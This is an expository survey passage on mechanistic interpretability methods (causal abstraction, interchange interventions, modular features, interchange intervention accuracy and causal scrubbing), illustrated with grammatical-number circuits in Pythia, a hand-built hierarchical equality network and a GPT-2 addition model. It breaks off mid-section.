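# Causal abstraction and modularity as tests of whether neural network components represent concepts

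## What it means for part of a network to stand for a concept

Causal abstraction and modularity analysis are two families of methods for checking claims about what happens inside neural networks. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain how a network computes its outputs by examining its internal activity and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers often report that some part of a network "represents" a concept, for example that a particular neuron stands for plural nouns or a particular direction stands for refusal. Such a claim can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

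### The parts of a network

Most of the work concerns language models built as transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

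$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and leave the others in place.

The attention term is the sum of several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Its residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token.

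Neurons and heads are obvious components because the architecture marks them off. But a list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a concept may lie along a direction that doesn't line up with any single axis, or in a subspace of several directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a toy example of a system that encodes "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The system can switch to (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) without changing its outward behaviour, provided that no nonlinear function intervenes. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons as natural units, but nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream.

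Sparse autoencoders are a popular way of looking for the slanted directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ make up. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z = E(h)$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises activity, so only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero for any one token. Each entry is a dictionary feature with its own direction in activation space. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the 512-dimensional vectors of Pythia-70m, a smaller model in the same family as pythia-1b. Training uses no human concepts; people name the features afterwards, and the names may not fit.

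### A concept as a variable

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that may have no human name. Testing for a concept requires a narrower definition, such as a property that a person can name and assign to inputs. Grammatical number is a convenient example because English verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is", "the keys are") and researchers have studied it in language models for a decade. It can be written as a variable, "number of the subject", with the values singular and plural and a rule that assigns one of them to every sentence.

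A component that tracks the number of the noun nearest the verb would match "number of the subject" on many sentences, but not on those beginning "The key to the cabinets", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that the fully trained pythia-1b makes its agreement errors on sentences like this, whose two nouns differ in number.

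Now suppose that a neuron is highly active on "keys" and quiet on "key". Someone who says that it represents number might mean any of these:

- Its activity correlates with the number of the subject.
- The network uses it as the number of the subject, so that the choice of verb depends on it.
- It does that job and nothing else.

Networks often have components that correlate with a concept but don't affect the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that more features in Pythia-70m respond to plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. A component that does control the verb may also have effects in many other contexts that nobody has examined.

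### Evidence that stops at correlation

The oldest way to interpret a neuron or a feature is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and see what they have in common. If those inputs are "keys", "dogs" and "houses", a researcher might label the feature "plural noun". The label can be wrong if the inputs are not varied enough. One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's features seemed to mark plural nouns for human beings, such as "children", and a collection of sentences about people would not have distinguished it from a feature for plural nouns in general. Researchers now often have another language model write the label, then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a good score does not confirm the feature's causal role, and that such scores can be high even for random structure.

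A more systematic method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the network's activations. Researchers record activations on many sentences labelled for grammatical number, train the probe on them, and measure its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. The probe may, however, have learned the task itself instead of using information already present in the activations. A standard control is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A large remaining difference is decent evidence that the activations carry information about grammatical number.

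A probe's accuracy is only evidence that the information is present in the activations, and later layers may never use it. Joshi and colleagues place probes on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal claims, which covers claims that A is associated with B but not that changing A would change B. Some other property encoded in earlier layers could be driving both the activations and the output. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if a model relies on an encoding, removing it should damage the model's performance. They tested this on BERT, an early transformer, and found that it relies on a linear encoding of grammatical number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs.

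### Changing a component to see what happens

To say what "removing" or "changing" amounts to, researchers borrow the notion of a causal model. In the definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use, a causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, that is, a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A two-line account of agreement is a causal model:

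$$N = \text{number of the subject}, \qquad V = \begin{cases}\textit{is} & \text{if } N = \text{singular}\\ \textit{are} & \text{if } N = \text{plural.}\end{cases}$$

The network itself is also a causal model, whose variables are activations and whose mechanisms are the arithmetic in its layers. An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. In the small model, setting $N$ to plural changes $V$ to "are", even though the sentence still contains "key". In the network, one can overwrite a neuron's activation in the middle of a run.

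Ablation is the simplest intervention. It sets a component to zero, its average or some other fixed value, which removes whatever the component contributed about the particular input. The choice of value matters. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes ablations in 20 language models, on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb. Removing fewer than four units brought every model down to chance. Removing more took them below chance, so that they chose the singular verb most of the time. If the ablation had only erased the subject's number, the models should have stayed at chance. The paper's interpretation is that singular is the default and the units mainly carry plural. In that case, switching them off comes close to setting $N$ to singular, though the singular noun before the verb may also have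 contributed to the errors.

Other results are broadly consistent with this but differ in how components encode singular and plural. The neurons that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b are very active on plural subjects, but about as active on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) identified a pair of units in an older type of network that reads one word at a time. Ablating unit 776 hurt agreement only for plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 hurt it only for singular ones. A variable with two values may therefore correspond to one component that encodes both, to a separate component for each, or to a component for only one of them.

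The interchange intervention avoids having to invent a value. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source, "The keys to the cabinet", and record the component's activation.
2. Run it on the base, "The key to the cabinet", but overwrite the component with the recorded activation when the computation gets there.
3. Let the rest of the network carry on, and see which verb it prefers.

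If the component corresponds to $N$, the network should now assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though its input contains "key". Researchers also call this intervention activation patching.

An interchange has the advantage of using a value from a real run. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand at the end of phrases such as "The dog that the woman sees". They then checked how the feature behaves without intervention. In such sentences it follows the number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), and Pythia-70m does not use it to make the verb agree with "dog". An interchange between "The dog that…" and "The dogs that…" should reveal this, because the feature's value would hardly differ between the two.

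### Necessity and sufficiency

These operations let one say more exactly what it is for a network to use a component. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient, in one common sense, if changing it alone is enough to change the behaviour. Yao and colleagues turn both into percentages. They measure the agreement gap $G$, the average log probability of the verb that fits the base sentence minus that of the verb that fits the source. With $C$ for the set of components under test,

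$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{\text{base}} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{average}}}{G^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{\text{base}} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{source}}}{G^{\text{base}} - G^{\text{source}}}.$$

In pythia-1b the gap is +3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a gap of 3.48 means that the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The test covered 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting them to their averages reduced the gap to +0.76, so they are (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%, necessary. Swapping in their source activations moved the gap to −2.29, which makes them 83% sufficient. Within the head, almost all of the effect runs along one of 256 directions, and the other 255 shift the gap very slightly the wrong way.

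Those figures are high for so few parts, but they fall short of 100%. Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. Such backup routes especially complicate tests of necessity. If a network holds two copies of the subject's number, ablating either one may change nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

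"Sufficient" also has a stricter sense. Barez and colleagues score sufficiency by ablating everything outside the component and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Yao and colleagues instead swap the component while the rest of the network runs as normal, because it is hard to say what "everything else" should include. A component could do well on one test and badly on the other, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same operation.

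Agreement involves a single variable, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Many experiments use a slightly richer task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

### Components that do several jobs

A component can be necessary and sufficient for agreement without being dedicated solely to grammatical number. Neurons that respond to unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, are easy to find. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite work by Dreyer and colleagues on an image classifier in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Barez and colleagues give a causal definition, under which a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and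 intervening on it must affect the behaviour associated with each. The usual explanation is that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. This remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Swapping a polysemantic neuron's activation between "key" and "keys" might change the verb as expected, but the experiment would not measure what else the neuron does. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) shows how this can happen in practice. The experiment reverses verb number in models ranging from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by reflecting the hidden state along one axis. During text generation, however, the procedure first checks the total probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were", and leaves the state unchanged if that total is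 too low. This precaution is meant to avoid affecting other words, which is sensible if the goal is grammatical inversions, but it means the experiment does not show what the same reflection would do everywhere else.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring this with a specificity score, which is the size of a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. The score depends heavily on which controls are chosen. For example, a component that also governs quotation marks will get a perfect score if the controls don't include quotation marks.

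Some of the available tests check whether a component named after a concept plays the causal role that the concept plays in a human-readable account of the task. Others check whether the component plays that role separately from the rest of the network.

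## When an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network

A three-line algorithm and a network with thousands of neurons have no variables in common, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the network to implement the algorithm. The same difficulty arises whenever people describe a system at two levels of detail. The definition interpretability researchers now use comes from general work on causal models.

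*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) motivates causal abstraction with an example of a coarse description that fails. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased heart disease in some dietary experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which current medical opinion holds to be harmful, and HDL, which it holds to be protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. Because "raising total cholesterol" covers several interventions with different results, a causal model that contains only the total can't predict all of those results correctly.

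### Two routes to the same state

Rubenstein and colleagues ask for two translations between a detailed model $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler model $\mathcal{H}$. The function $\tau$ turns states of $\mathcal{L}$ into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and the function $\omega$ turns interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. Write $\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ for the state that $\mathcal{L}$ reaches under the intervention $i$. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ if

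$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the equation as two routes that have to end in the same place. On the left, one intervenes in the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. If the routes always agree, anyone who wants to know what an intervention would do to the network can work it out in the algorithm instead.

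The equation has two side conditions. Every state and every intervention of $\mathcal{H}$ must have at least one counterpart in $\mathcal{L}$, since otherwise the algorithm could contain variables that correspond to nothing in the network. The translation $\omega$ must also preserve the way interventions build on each other. In Rubenstein and colleagues' example of a room with two light bulbs, removing the first bulb is part of removing both, so the translated interventions must be related in the same way.

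The original definition compares probability distributions. A neural network is usually deterministic once its input is fixed, so the 2025 journal version of Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* compares single states, as the equation above does.

### Separate groups of neurons for separate variables

Beckers and Halpern objected that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. It is meant to relate models that differ only in inessential detail, but they constructed exact transformations between models that differ in ways most people would consider essential. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between two models. A convenient choice of $\omega$ can too, because the definition allows one to choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$.

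Beckers and Halpern responded with a series of stricter definitions. These successively remove the probabilities, make $\tau$ determine $\omega$, and consider all potential interventions rather than only a chosen list. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires $\tau$ to map a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. They also conjectured that the next strictest definition is equivalent to it under a few minor technical conditions, though *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that satisfy the weaker definition but not the stronger.

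A constructive abstraction of a network starts from an alignment, which divides the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm plus a leftover group that the algorithm ignores. The alignment also includes a function for each variable's group that computes the variable's value from the group's activations. Together, the groups and functions fully determine $\tau$ and $\omega$.

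In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, $\omega$ covers only interventions that set whole groups. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the reason with 99 voters who fall into three blocs of 33 and are influenced by two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each bloc's total. Running an advertisement means the same thing at both levels, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear high-level equivalent, because one vote does not determine the bloc's total. Overwriting half of a group of neurons raises the same problem.

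### A network small enough to check by hand

The standard worked example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. Two triangles followed by two squares give "true", as do a triangle and a square followed by a triangle and a pentagon. Two triangles followed by a square and a pentagon give "false". The task interests psychologists because it requires comparing relations and not just objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

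The obvious algorithm has four inputs, two intermediate variables and an output:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where square brackets mean "true if the statement inside holds, false otherwise". Geiger, Harding and Icard pair it with a hand-built network whose inputs are 0s and 1s. The network has four input neurons $x$, two hidden layers $h$ and $g$ of four neurons each, and one output neuron $y$:

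$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & h_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \\
h_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), & h_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3), \\
g_1 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), & g_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2), \\
g_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), & g_4 &= \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4),
\end{aligned}$$

$$y = \text{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99g_3 - 0.99g_4).$$

ReLU is a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Every weight in the two hidden layers is 1, −1 or 0, and the four output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99.

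At most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, and their sum is the size of the gap between the first two inputs, $p = |x_1 - x_2|$. In the same way $h_3 + h_4$ is the gap in the second pair, $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $p - q$ and $q - p$, each with negatives replaced by 0, and copies $p$ and $q$. The output is therefore

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big).$$

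The last two output weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, two unequal pairs would give $y = 1.98$ instead of 0, and the network would get them wrong. The larger network in the journal paper by Geiger and colleagues follows the same formula, with $-(1-\varepsilon)$ for a small $\varepsilon$ in place of −0.99.

The alignment pairs each $A_i$ with $x_i$, $B_1$ with the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$, $B_2$ with $\{h_3, h_4\}$ and $C$ with $y$, and leaves the second hidden layer unpaired. $B_1$ counts as true when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, $B_2$ when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal, and $C$ when $y$ is 0.

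Now take (0, 1, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 1) as the source.

| Run | $h$ | $g$ | $y$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | false | false |
| Source | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | false | false |
| Base, with $h_1, h_2$ from the source | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | true | true |
| Base, with $h_3, h_4$ from the source | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | true | true |

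In the third row, the first pair of hidden neurons takes the values it has when the first two inputs are equal. The algorithm predicts that $C$ is true, because the swap makes $B_1$ true and $B_2$ is already true, since the base ends in 1, 1. The network also outputs "true". Both the base and the source give "false" when run normally, so the swap can't have produced "true" by copying the source's output. The network must have combined information about the source's first pair of inputs with information about the base's second pair.

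The remaining cases can be covered together because, with inputs of 0 and 1, each gap is either 0 or 1, whichever runs the hidden values come from. If the gaps differ, $y$ is 0.01, and otherwise it is 0. The two routes therefore agree for every interchange of these groups, so the algorithm is an exact constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs. For the larger network, which uses three shapes as its objects, Geiger and colleagues count 81 inputs, 6,561 interchanges with one source and 531,441 with two, and they supply code that confirms the match.

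Comparing outputs alone would have given much weaker evidence. On 0s and 1s, the right answer is "true" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a rival algorithm that compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares the results, gives the same output on all 16 inputs. But the network does not use this algorithm, because no group of its hidden neurons could stand for the variable "first equals third". The first and third inputs are equal in (0, 0, 0, 0) but not in (0, 0, 1, 1), yet every hidden neuron is at 0 on both. Geiger and colleagues similarly point out that LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near a given input, gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, whatever happens inside them.

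### The inputs on which the match holds

The network accepts any real numbers as inputs, and on some of them the match fails. It answers "false" when $|p - q|$ is greater than $0.99(p + q)$. If $p$ is the larger gap, this condition becomes

$$p - q > 0.99p + 0.99q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0.01p > 1.99q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 199q.$$

On the input (0, 200, 0, 1), both pairs are unequal and the algorithm answers "true". The gaps are 200 and 1, so $y = 199 - 198.99 = 0.01$ and the network answers "false". Moving the last two weights closer to −1 raises the limit, which is $(2 - \varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ in general, but the network is still wrong on some inputs for any positive $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the network answers "true" to everything. The gaps between the three shapes in the journal paper differ by a factor of at most about 1.24, far below the limit.

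The values inside the network need a similar restriction. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal to 1. If someone forced them to these values, the rule "true when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal" would set $B_1$ to true, while the rest of the network would behave as if the gap were 2. Geiger and colleagues' recipe for interchange experiments avoids this by leaving the translation undefined for activations that no input produces. A claim that an algorithm abstracts a network therefore applies only to a particular set of inputs and the activations they produce.

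One could also change the algorithm so that $P$ and $Q$ are the sizes of the two gaps and the output is true when the larger is at most 199 times the smaller. This algorithm matches the network on all real inputs, and even when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are forced to 1. On inputs of 0 and 1, both this algorithm and the original are exact abstractions of the network, though the original uses equality and this one uses distance. Choosing between them requires either a wider set of inputs or some reason to prefer the simpler concept.

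Geiger, Harding and Icard face a version of this choice when they ask when a component represents a property. They require that the component carry information about the property, that the system use that information, and that the component be able to misrepresent the property. The hidden neurons in the example meet all three criteria. They misrepresent the property in the third row of the table, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have their "equal" values although the first two inputs are 0 and 1, and the output is wrong as a result.

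Mistakes that a network makes without any intervention are harder to classify. If the network treats one unequal pair as equal, a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception will match the network perfectly, and relative to that algorithm the network has made no mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simplicity might justify this preference, as might the fact that some larger system treats the output as an error and corrects it, but neither reason comes from the definition of abstraction.

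Trained networks seldom match a simple algorithm exactly, so graded versions of the definition are useful. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) introduced one that measures how much the results of the two routes differ. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score used in most experiments on language models, is another.

### Concepts that share neurons

The hand-built network keeps its two intermediate variables in separate neurons. A constructive abstraction requires this separation because its groups of neurons must not overlap, but the polysemantic neurons described earlier suggest that trained networks often lack it. If one neuron helps to encode both $B_1$ and $B_2$, it has to go into one group or the other, and overwriting it to set one variable will disturb the other.

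Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons that encode two yes-or-no concepts, $a$ and $b$, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

$$n_1 = 0.940a + 0.342b, \qquad n_2 = -0.342a + 0.940b.$$

A later unit should output 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. It computes $1.282n_1 + 0.598n_2$, which equals $a + b$, and checks whether the result is 2. The network performs this task perfectly. Suppose a researcher wants to change $a$ to 1 in a base with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, whose neurons are at (0.342, 0.940). The source has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and its neurons are at (0.940, −0.342). Under the algorithm, the output should then be 1. Swapping only $n_1$ gives a sum of 1.77, swapping only $n_2$ gives 0.23, and swapping both gives 1 because it replaces $b$ as well. None of these sums is 2, so the output is 0 every time, and a researcher who tried only these swaps would wrongly conclude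 that the network has no variable $a$.

Adding (0.940, −0.342) to the base activations works. This gives (1.282, 0.598), the sum is 2, and the output is 1. In general, the intervention computes the current value of $a$ as $0.940n_1 - 0.342n_2$, subtracts it from the desired value, and moves the activations by the difference along the direction for $a$. The new activations still depend on what the neurons would otherwise have computed, which preserves $b$. An ordinary intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant, so it can't keep that dependence.

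Geiger and colleagues therefore widen the definition of an intervention. An interventional is any operation that takes a model's existing mechanisms and returns new ones. On its own that is far too permissive, since it includes every possible way of rewriting the network. They keep only sets of operations that behave as setting separate variables does, which comes down to two rules:

- Setting two different features gives the same result in either order.
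- Setting the same feature twice gives the same result as the second setting alone.

A set of operations that follows both rules is an intervention algebra. For example, a single variable holds the number 472, and one operation changes the tens digit to 9 while another changes the last digit to 0. The result is 490 in either order, and changing the tens digit again replaces the 9. The digits behave as separate variables even though they are stored in one.

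Reversing a value breaks the second rule, because doing it twice restores the original. The reflection described in the previous section, which reverses verb number in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, breaks the rule in this way. It can show that an axis affects the verb, but it doesn't set the axis to "singular" or "plural".

Geiger and colleagues use these pieces to define modular features. They first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes the activations in new coordinates without losing information. The features are the new coordinates, and they are modular because the operations that set them form an intervention algebra. In the tilted example, the map rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, so that $a$ and $b$ each have their own coordinate. An algorithm then abstracts the network if it is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network.

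"Modular" has a weak meaning here, because every invertible map produces coordinates that follow the two rules. That a feature is modular in this sense is therefore no evidence that the network uses it, or that it works independently of the rest of the network. The evidence has to come from testing whether the re-described network responds to interventions as the algorithm does, and its strength depends on how freely the researcher may choose the map. Sometimes a simple map is enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, in a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two intermediate variables, but could recover both by learning a rotation of a hidden layer from data.

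## Scoring a hypothesis with interchange interventions

There are usually too many interchanges to try them all, so researchers run a sample and count how many turn out as the algorithm predicts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a simple example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on prompts such as "2+3+4=" until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, and then asked in what order it does the adding. A test of one possible order goes like this:

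1. Write the high-level model. Here it adds the first two numbers and then the third, so $P = X + Y$ and the output is $P + Z$.
2. Fix an alignment. Pîslar and colleagues paired $P$ with a 256-dimensional subspace of one layer's residual stream, which holds 768 numbers for each of the prompt's six tokens. They found the subspace with distributed alignment search (DAS), a training method covered in the next section.
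3. Sample a base and a source, say 2+3+4 and 9+5+10.
4. Work out the prediction. With $P$ at its source value of 14 and $Z$ still at 4, the answer should be 18.
5. Intervene. In the run on the base, give the subspace its source value.
6. Compare. The swap succeeds if the network answers 18.

The share of successes over many pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Write $\mathcal{L}_{P \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on the base $b$ when the component aligned with $P$ has its value from the source $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{P \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the high-level model's output after the matching change. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs,

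$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,s) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{P \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{P \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

The pair in step 3 also distinguishes this hypothesis from the alternatives. If the component held only $X$, the answer should be 9 + 3 + 4 = 16. It should be 11 for $Y$, 15 for $Z$, 17 for $Y + Z$, 22 for $X + Z$ and 24 for the whole sum. The network answers 9 without an intervention, so it is unlikely to get 18 by accident.

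Before running the interventions, researchers usually discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis rather than against the network's ability to do the task.

### What an idle component would score

An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what an idle component, one with no effect on the output, would score. Swapping an idle component leaves the base answer in place, so it passes whenever the high-level model predicts that the swap changes nothing. In the addition task, two random inputs have the same $X + Y$ 6.7% of the time, so an idle component would score 6.7% on the hypothesis above. In subject-verb agreement, half of all random pairs have the same number if singular and plural are equally common, so an idle component would score 50%. A swap that disrupted the network so much that it chose at random between two verbs would also score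 about 50%. An IIA of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of a link to $X + Y$ but almost no evidence of a link to agreement.

Dropping the pairs on which nothing should change brings the idle component's score down to zero. A component that carries everything the network needs for its answer poses the opposite problem. Swapping it turns the base answer into the source answer, which is what the high-level model predicts if $P$ is the whole sum. Pîslar and colleagues call that high-level model the trivial model. It scored 100% at every layer of GPT-2 small, but it gives no information about how the network adds. The most informative pairs are therefore the ones where the predicted answer differs from the network's normal answers to both inputs.

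### The first large test on a language model

According to Pîslar and colleagues, Geiger and others argued in 2021 that such tests should use values from real inputs, because the input and the high-level model together determine what those values mean. The 2021 experiments were on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates containing quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither entails nor contradicts the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book". A tree-shaped algorithm computed the correct answers by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences.

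On the hardest test set, BERT got 88.5% right and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the tree. They wrote 13 hypotheses, each stating that the network works out the relation between one pair of words or phrases and uses that relation to reach its answer. For each hypothesis, they tried dozens of locations in BERT and ran the swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples, about a million swaps per location.

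They linked two examples if the swap worked in both directions, then looked for the largest clique, a group in which every example is linked to every other. They based their main score on this clique rather than on the average success rate. On a clique, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network. They also required at least one link on which the swap should change the answer, which excludes components that have no effect on it.

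The best result was for the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases, excluding quantifiers ("book" rather than "every book"). At one location in BERT's fourth layer, the clique held 383 of the 1,000 examples. The other 12 hypotheses reached between 5.5% and 21.4% in BERT, and no hypothesis got above 2.5% in the LSTM. Probes detected information about the noun-phrase relation at nearly every BERT location tested, while the interventions picked out only a few.

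The evidence for that exact variable is less clear. The researchers tried about twenty alternatives that added or removed a word, and all of them produced smaller cliques. But adding the subject noun of one sentence gave 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer. A clique also needs only one pair on which the answer should change, so most of its other pairs could be ones on which the answer should stay the same.

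### Resampling everything else

In 2022, Chan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing, a test that also interferes with the parts of the network that an interchange leaves alone. The researcher first states which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what variable each of them carries. Each part that supposedly doesn't matter then gets its activations from a random other input, while each part that does matter gets them from another input on which its variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the network's performance shouldn't get worse.

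Suppose that component A adds 3 points to the right verb's lead and component B adds 1, and that the hypothesis is that only A carries the subject's number. Swapping A between a singular and a plural sentence makes the source's verb win by 3 − 1 = 2 points, so the hypothesis gets an IIA of 100%. Causal scrubbing gives B a random value, which opposes A half of the time. The right verb still wins, but its average lead drops from 4 points to 3, and a score based on the network's confidence will show the drop. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b is a real example. Swapping it reversed the average gap between the verbs, but not by the full amount.

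Scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that an interchange intervention would reject. Suppose the hypothesis is that A and B both carry the subject's number, but B has no effect on the verb. Scrubbing gives both components values from sentences whose subjects have the same number as the original, so the network does as well as before. An interchange on B alone would reveal the mistake, because the verb would stay the same.

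Asiaee (2026) writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that causal scrubbing can either test whether a reduced explanation is faithful to the network or measure how much the selected components affect the behaviour, depending on the score. A high scrubbing score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a high IIA.

### A score of 78%, taken apart

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an alignment in which 70% of the swaps succeed means that the high-level model is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading account of the network. Partial scores like this are normal in their addition network. Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers has its own subspace. By layer 11, only the total is left. The transition between these layers is gradual, and $X + Y$ scores better than the other partial sums, but only the trivial hypothesis is fully accurate. $X + Y$ probably has this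 advantage because GPT-2 small can attend to $X$ when it processes $Y$ but can't attend to $Z$, which comes later.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an imperfect hypothesis holds. Their main example is GPT-2 small fine-tuned to judge a formula about six tokens:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ each state that a certain two tokens differ, and $o_3$ that another two are the same. Each of the three is true half of the time. The network answers 99.7% of test prompts correctly, and Li and colleagues discarded the ones it got wrong.

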